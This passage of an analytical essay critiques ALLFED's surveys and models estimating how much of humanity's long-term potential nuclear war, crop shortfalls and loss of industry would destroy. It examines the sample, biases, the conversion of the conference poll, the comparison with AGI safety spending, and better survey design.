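Only the difference that the catastrophe makes should count. Let *a* be the chance that AI destroys everything of value without the catastrophe, and *a*′ the chance with it. Let *k* be the fraction of the future's value that remains, because of worse human values, if AI doesn't destroy it. Then

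*L* = 1 − *k* × (1 − *a*′) / (1 − *a*)

If both chances are 20% and *k* is 96%, the loss is 4%. The AI risk that would exist without the catastrophe cancels out, however large it is. If the catastrophe also disrupts safety work and raises the chance of an AI disaster from 20% to 25%, the loss is 10%. A respondent who compared the damaged future with one free of AI risk would answer 28%, mostly because of the risk that existed anyway.

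The same mistake can affect comparisons of values. The alternative to a traumatized society's AGI is the AGI people would have built otherwise, not one with ideal values. If a company or government was already likely to use AI to take power, a war that put a different group in charge might change the expected future only slightly.

AI risk could also cause the catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut down electricity worldwide to stop a rogue AGI. An analyst could count the resulting loss of potential under industry, because the factories stopped, or under AI, because the AGI made the shutdown necessary. Counting it under both would repeat the mistake of counting lost cities twice.

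Overlap also complicates estimates of how much good prevention would do. If better safety methods would make AGI safe even after a nuclear war, then AGI safety work would already have prevented part of the harm that resilient foods seem to prevent. A model that treats the two risks as independent would count that benefit twice, once for resilient foods and once for AGI safety work. To measure the overlap, researchers could ask respondents to estimate the chance of each bad AI outcome if the catastrophe happens and if it doesn't.

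## What researchers answered and how far the answers can be relied on

Eight of the 32 researchers who received ALLFED's survey answered it. Denkenberger and colleagues report that, on average, the respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, and a 10% agricultural shortfall would destroy 13%. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, chose the figures for a second version of the model himself. His averages were 7% and 0.03%, lower than the respondents' by a factor of 6 for the war and about 430 for the shortfall.

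ALLFED's researchers also have figures for a worldwide loss of industry, from a poll of a conference audience and again from Sandberg.

| Catastrophe | Average answer | Sandberg's average |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 42% (survey) | 7% |
| 10% agricultural shortfall | 13% (survey) | 0.03% |
| Global loss of industry | 16% (conference poll) | 7% |

80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to work on, had an older estimate of 30% for nuclear war. This is closer to the survey's average than to Sandberg's estimate, but it is only weak support for that average, because the field is small and respondents may have already seen the 80,000 Hours figure.

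The answers probably date from 2018 or 2019. Denkenberger described early results in 2018, and a forum draft by Denkenberger and colleagues already contains the 13% average and cites web pages visited in August 2019. The respondents therefore seem to have answered before COVID-19, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and most of the recent progress in AI, any of which could have changed their minds.

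### What the averages hide

Denkenberger and colleagues keep the individual answers in the model's files, but the paper gives a "5th percentile" and a "95th percentile" for each question. With only eight answers, these are the lowest and highest answers. An anonymous reviewer noticed this while assessing the paper for The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research. The Unjournal had three people assess the paper and invited Denkenberger and colleagues to reply.

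The answers ranged from 1% to 90% for nuclear war and from 0.03% to 40% for the shortfall. The eight shortfall answers averaged 13%, but without the 40% answer the average was about 9%.

Four of the eight respondents were affiliates of ALLFED and two were authors of the paper. The paper doesn't specify whether these groups overlap, so between two and four respondents were neither. The reviewer suggested repeating the analysis without anyone connected to ALLFED, which could change the results substantially. If exactly four respondents were outsiders, their average answer for nuclear war could have been anywhere from 1% to 83% and still fit the published average and range. Both extremes are unlikely, but only the individual answers could rule them out.

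The lowest answer for the shortfall, 0.03%, matches Sandberg's average, so at least one respondent agreed with him. That respondent could have been Sandberg himself, because two authors took part and the paper doesn't name them.

The respondents and Sandberg also disagreed about how the two catastrophes compare. On average, respondents thought the shortfall would do nearly a third as much long-run damage as the war, while Sandberg thought it would do less than one two-hundredth as much. If a shortfall could damage the far future only by leading to a full-scale nuclear war, the respondents' averages would imply a 31% chance that it did so, and Sandberg's estimates would imply about 0.4%.

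A 31% chance might be reasonable after a regional nuclear war, but it seems far too high after a volcanic eruption. The survey gave both as examples in the same question, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of the war and others mainly of the eruption.

### The conference poll

The poll took place at Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco in 2018. The audience heard a presentation and then estimated how much of the far future's potential a worldwide loss of industry would destroy. Denkenberger and colleagues offered four ranges: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. They converted each answer to roughly the geometric mean of its range (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), so 10% to 100% became 30% and 1% to 10% became 3%.

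Half of the audience chose the top range. Nearly everyone else must have chosen 1% to 10%, since the 5th percentile of the converted answers was 3%. The average of 16% therefore depends heavily on how the researchers converted the ranges. The next table assumes that the audience split evenly between the top two ranges.

| Value used for each range | 10% to 100% | 1% to 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
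| Lowest possible | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean, rounded | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |
| Mean, if answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 39% | 3.9% | 21.5% |
| Midpoint | 55% | 5.5% | 30% |
| Highest possible | 100% | 10% | 55% |

The geometric mean is a natural choice if people think in multiples, so that an answer is as likely to fall between 10% and 20% as between 20% and 40%. But even then it is too low to use in calculating an average. Half of the answers in the top range would be below 32% and half above, but those above would be further from 32%, so the mean of all answers in that range would be 39%. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore probably understated the audience's average, unless most people in the top range meant something close to 10%.

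The audience then estimated the loss again, supposing that someone had spent about $30 million on preparation. From the two sets of estimates, Denkenberger and colleagues calculated that preparation would avert 40% of the loss on average. But the audience chose from wide ranges, which measure such a change poorly. Someone who thought preparation would cut the loss from 90% to 20% would choose the same range both times and appear to expect no benefit. Someone who thought it would cut the loss from 11% to 9% would change their answer from 30% to 3%, and appear to expect a tenfold reduction.

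### How much depends on the shortfall figure

The 13% for agricultural shortfalls, the most influential input in the survey-based food model, can be checked against the rest of that model. Denkenberger's inputs include a probability of about 3% a year for a 10% shortfall. If each shortfall destroyed 13% of the remaining potential, shortfalls alone would be expected to destroy about 32% of humanity's potential within a century. Nuclear war, with a probability of 0.6% a year and a 42% loss each time, would by itself be expected to destroy about 22%. Both figures exceed the total existential risk from all causes assumed in the AI half of the same model, which averages 16% over the next 100 years.

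Some of the difference could come from partial losses, which the survey's percentages include and a figure for existential risk does not. But a third of the entire future is a very large loss to expect from bad harvests. With Sandberg's inputs, shortfalls would destroy only about 0.03% of the future in a century. Either the respondents greatly overestimated the lasting harm from a shortfall, or the 16% leaves out most of the danger, and the first seems more likely.

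The industry model uses the same 13%. Nobody had asked the conference audience about losing a tenth of the world's industry, so Denkenberger and colleagues used the researchers' answer about losing a tenth of the world's food. They reasoned that some industrial disasters would also cut food production by about that much. However, they note that if the disaster struck mainly rich countries, people there might have to eat almost no animal products. This would free crops now used as feed and could offset the whole shortfall.

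The substitution makes losing a tenth of industry seem nearly as harmful as losing all of it (13% compared with 16%). Denkenberger and colleagues reply that the figures are consistent because the poll's conversion capped its highest answers at 30%, while one survey respondent was free to write 40%. With midpoints, the comparison would be 13% with 30%. But the two figures still come from different people answering different questions, and the substituted 13% was the most influential input in this model too.

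The paper gives Sandberg's average for the loss of a tenth of industry as 0.4%. This looks like a mistake, because he gave the same range, 0.001% to 0.1%, for the food shortfall, and the average there was 0.03%.

### The comparison with AGI safety

The next table gives the ratio of preparation's cost-effectiveness to that of AGI safety, and the probability that preparation is more cost-effective. The full programme would cost about $100 million for food in the survey-based model and $30 million to $50 million for industry.

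| Spending on preparation | Survey- or poll-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Food, next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| Food, average dollar | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| Food, last dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |
| Industry, next dollar | 5,000 times (over 99%) | 20 times (99%) |
| Industry, average dollar | 100 times (95%) | 0.2 times (76%) |
| Industry, last dollar | 20 times (88%) | 0.05 times (50%) |

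In Sandberg's result for the average dollar spent on industry, preparation is on average only a fifth as cost-effective as AGI safety, but has a 76% chance of being more cost-effective. Both can be true because AGI safety has a small chance of being enormously cost-effective, which raises its average far above its typical value.

The food paper's abstract gives probabilities of 86% and 95% for the last dollar, while its results table and conclusion give 84% and 93%. The abstract's figures may come from an earlier run. On ALLFED's website, a summary of the industry paper by Denkenberger and colleagues gives 50% to 88% as the average over $40 million in spending. In the paper itself, that range is for the last dollar, and the range for the average dollar is 76% to 95%.

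The next dollar does so well in the models because they assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. People had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods and less than $100,000 on preparing for a loss of industry, whereas the models assume that AGI safety will already have $3 billion. The reviewer doubted that spending on an invention has logarithmic returns. If a food works only once researchers have finished developing it, the first dollar achieves nothing by itself. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that early research is cheap and improves the odds of success, which is reasonable, but they didn't test other assumptions about returns.

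The researchers tested how many inputs they would have to make pessimistic before AGI safety became the better use of the next dollar. In the food models, it took three in the survey-based version and five in Sandberg's. In the industry models, it took seven and four, respectively. But they set each pessimistic input to its 5th or 95th percentile, which for the survey's inputs is only as pessimistic as the most sceptical of eight people.

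The reviewer also found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could avert about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

### Whether both sides measure the same loss

The AI half of the food model contains no survey. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted it from work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. With average values, it works roughly as follows:

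1. Existential risk over the next 100 years is 16%, and AI accounts for 26% of it, which makes about 4%. A direct estimate of the loss from AGI is 8%. The 4% gets two thirds of the weight, so the combined loss is about 5%.
2. About 500 people will be working on AGI safety when it matters. Doubling their total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes.
3. One more researcher now does 1.4 times as much good as the average member of that added group, and eventually brings the number of extra researchers to 2.3.
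4. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

Together, these values imply that a dollar saves about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² of humanity's potential, which is within the model's range of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹.

The two sides of the comparison measure slightly different losses. The AI side gives two thirds of its weight to existential risk, which excludes moderate losses. An AGI that permanently made the future 20% worse would count in full under the survey's wording but hardly at all in the 4% figure. Including such outcomes would make AGI safety look better.

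The numbers also came from different groups of people. Someone who tends to give high percentages would probably do so for both nuclear war and AI, and much of that tendency would cancel in a ratio of the two answers. It can't cancel if one group answers about food and another about AI. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that their two submodels have different structures and therefore different biases.

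The reviewer objected that a mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent beside a very poor case for AGI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues responded by comparing resilient foods with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's estimate of how much existential risk its last dollar would remove. They calculated that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. Funders may have overlooked an extremely cost-effective way to reduce existential risk, but we would also expect a gap this large if the estimated losses were much too high.

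### Biases in who answered and how

Three quarters of the people ALLFED contacted didn't reply, and those who expected food catastrophes to matter greatly for the far future had more reason to answer. If the 24 who didn't reply shared Sandberg's average of 7% for nuclear war, the average for all 32 would be about 16% instead of 42%. For the shortfall, it would be about 3% instead of 13%.

Respondents could also guess that ALLFED hoped for high numbers, and some may have given them to be helpful. Denkenberger and colleagues discuss this possibility and expect ALLFED's own members to overestimate the harm from nuclear war, overestimate the value of resilient foods and understate their uncertainty. They add that a question about "percent mitigation" assumes the work would do some good.

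The question is also hard to answer well because it requires an understanding of climate, farming, international politics, economic recovery and AI. Denkenberger and colleagues suspect that people who couldn't answer it may have answered an easier question instead, such as how terrible a nuclear war would be.

Almost all of these biases would raise the estimated loss, but that doesn't make Sandberg's figures right. The reviewer described Sandberg's version as "just another survey with an n of 1", and thought Sandberg had probably seen the survey's results before choosing his inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had kept the survey-based inputs from him, but accepted that well-known early estimates could have influenced people throughout such a small field. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who also reviewed the paper, was more forgiving. He thought that the people who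 know most about a subject usually have a stake in it, and that disclosing the stake was enough. He disclosed his own stake, which was that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague who had served on his doctoral committee.

Denkenberger and colleagues left respondents' 1-to-10 confidence ratings out of the industry model when they reused the 13%. Weighting the answers by these ratings could have changed the estimate. If one person answers 90% with a confidence of 2 and another answers 10% with a confidence of 8, the plain average is 50%, but the weighted average is 26%. However, confident people aren't necessarily more accurate, and nobody had defined the scale. A range, such as "between 1% and 60%", would have been more useful to the modellers.

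Denkenberger was right to object when a forum table listed expected losses as existential risk, but the mistake is easy to make when a single percentage combines small and total losses.

### Whether anyone can predict effects on the far future

All of these figures assume that people can predict, at least roughly, how an event would affect the far future. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the worry that they can't.

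In its simple form, the worry is that every act has countless accidental consequences, which could easily outweigh the intended one. Denkenberger and colleagues think this problem disappears if we judge acts by what we can reasonably expect. We have no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of storing seeds will be bad rather than good, so they shouldn't change our decision.

They accept that a more complex form of cluelessness does apply to their work, in which we have reasons to expect large side effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. Feeding people after a nuclear war, for example, might preserve trust between countries, but it might also keep in power the governments that started the war. We can't assume that these effects cancel, because we have a specific reason to expect each one.

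Denkenberger and colleagues estimated one harmful side effect: governments might keep more nuclear weapons if they knew people would still have food. After scientists predicted nuclear winter, the number of deaths people expected from a war rose about tenfold. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which would have reduced the damage from a war by perhaps 10%. If governments respond this weakly to the expected harm, a food plan would lose only about 1% of its benefit through larger arsenals. To allow for error, the survey-based model uses an average of 4%, and Sandberg's uses 0.4%. The estimate is crude but better than ignoring the effect, though the same method can't account for side effects nobody has thought of.

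Their general reply is that harm seems unlikely overall, that readers should treat the results in an "epistemically reserved manner", and that anyone who sets priorities based on the far future has to accept this kind of uncertainty. The last point is fair, but the uncertainty should also lower the stated probabilities. If there is a 30% chance that the model is too flawed to give any guidance, and in that case the odds between resilient foods and AGI safety are even, the 84% for the last dollar on food falls to about 74%.

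Janzwood agreed that much of the uncertainty was unavoidable, but he wanted the paper to identify the parts that research could reduce, such as how resilient foods would affect people's health and resistance to disease.

Denkenberger and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the far future. They cite an estimate that preparing for 10% shortfalls would save lives in the present generation for between $0.20 and $400 each. The uncertainty is still large, but researchers can study deaths within a few years of a disaster much more directly than humanity's prospects over a billion years.

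### How to ask better questions

A better survey would ask about one event at a time. A regional nuclear war and a volcanic eruption need separate questions, even if they cut harvests equally, because they could affect trust and the risk of further war very differently.

It would also have to state the baseline, such as the value of the future expected without the event, with immediate extinction counted as zero. Respondents should be able to give losses above 100% or below zero.

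The central questions would ask about outcomes that can't occur together. Respondents would estimate the probability of each outcome with and without the war, and then, in a separate question, how much of the future's value it would destroy. One person's answers might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Long-run outcome | Probability without the war | Probability with the war | Share of value lost |
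|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 12% | 100% |
| Survival, but industry gone for good | 2% | 8% | 95% |
| Lasting industry, but much worse values or rulers | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| None of these | 68% | 50% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | |

Without the war, humanity can expect 80.1% of the value it would have if none of the three bad outcomes happened. With the war, it can expect 68.4%. The loss caused by the war is 1 − 68.4/80.1, or about 15%. A respondent who considered only the world after the war would have answered 32%, which includes risks that existed anyway. With two columns of probabilities, the modeller can remove those risks, so respondents don't have to do the arithmetic in their heads.

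Readers could also replace judgements they reject with their own. For example, if a permanently pre-industrial world kept half of the future's value, the loss caused by the war would be about 11%.

For the comparison with AGI, the same respondents should answer matching questions that use the same definition of loss. They should give a range for each answer instead of a confidence rating. Researchers could then publish each respondent's answers without names, noting any connection to ALLFED.

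Denkenberger and colleagues recommend that future work use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. A respondent who assumed that coal would be unavailable after a collapse might learn why another expected it to be plentiful. The process might not produce agreement, since months of argument in the forecasting tournament hardly changed participants' views. But it would show whether answers of 90% and 1% reflected different beliefs about recovery, different values or different readings of the question.

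They also suggest scoring respondents with the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which gives higher scores to people who answer differently for different cases and similarly when a case is repeated. For example, a researcher could ask about a 5%, a 10% and a 30% shortfall, then repeat one of them later in different words. Someone who gave the same percentage for all three sizes, or very different percentages for the repeated one, would probably be guessing. The index can't identify people who are consistently wrong, so researchers would also need questions with known answers, such as how far harvests fell after past eruptions.

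All this would take respondents much longer than ALLFED's six questions, which three quarters of the people it contacted didn't answer. Paying respondents and asking about only one or two catastrophes would help. Fifteen complete tables about one nuclear war would probably be more useful than a hundred single percentages.
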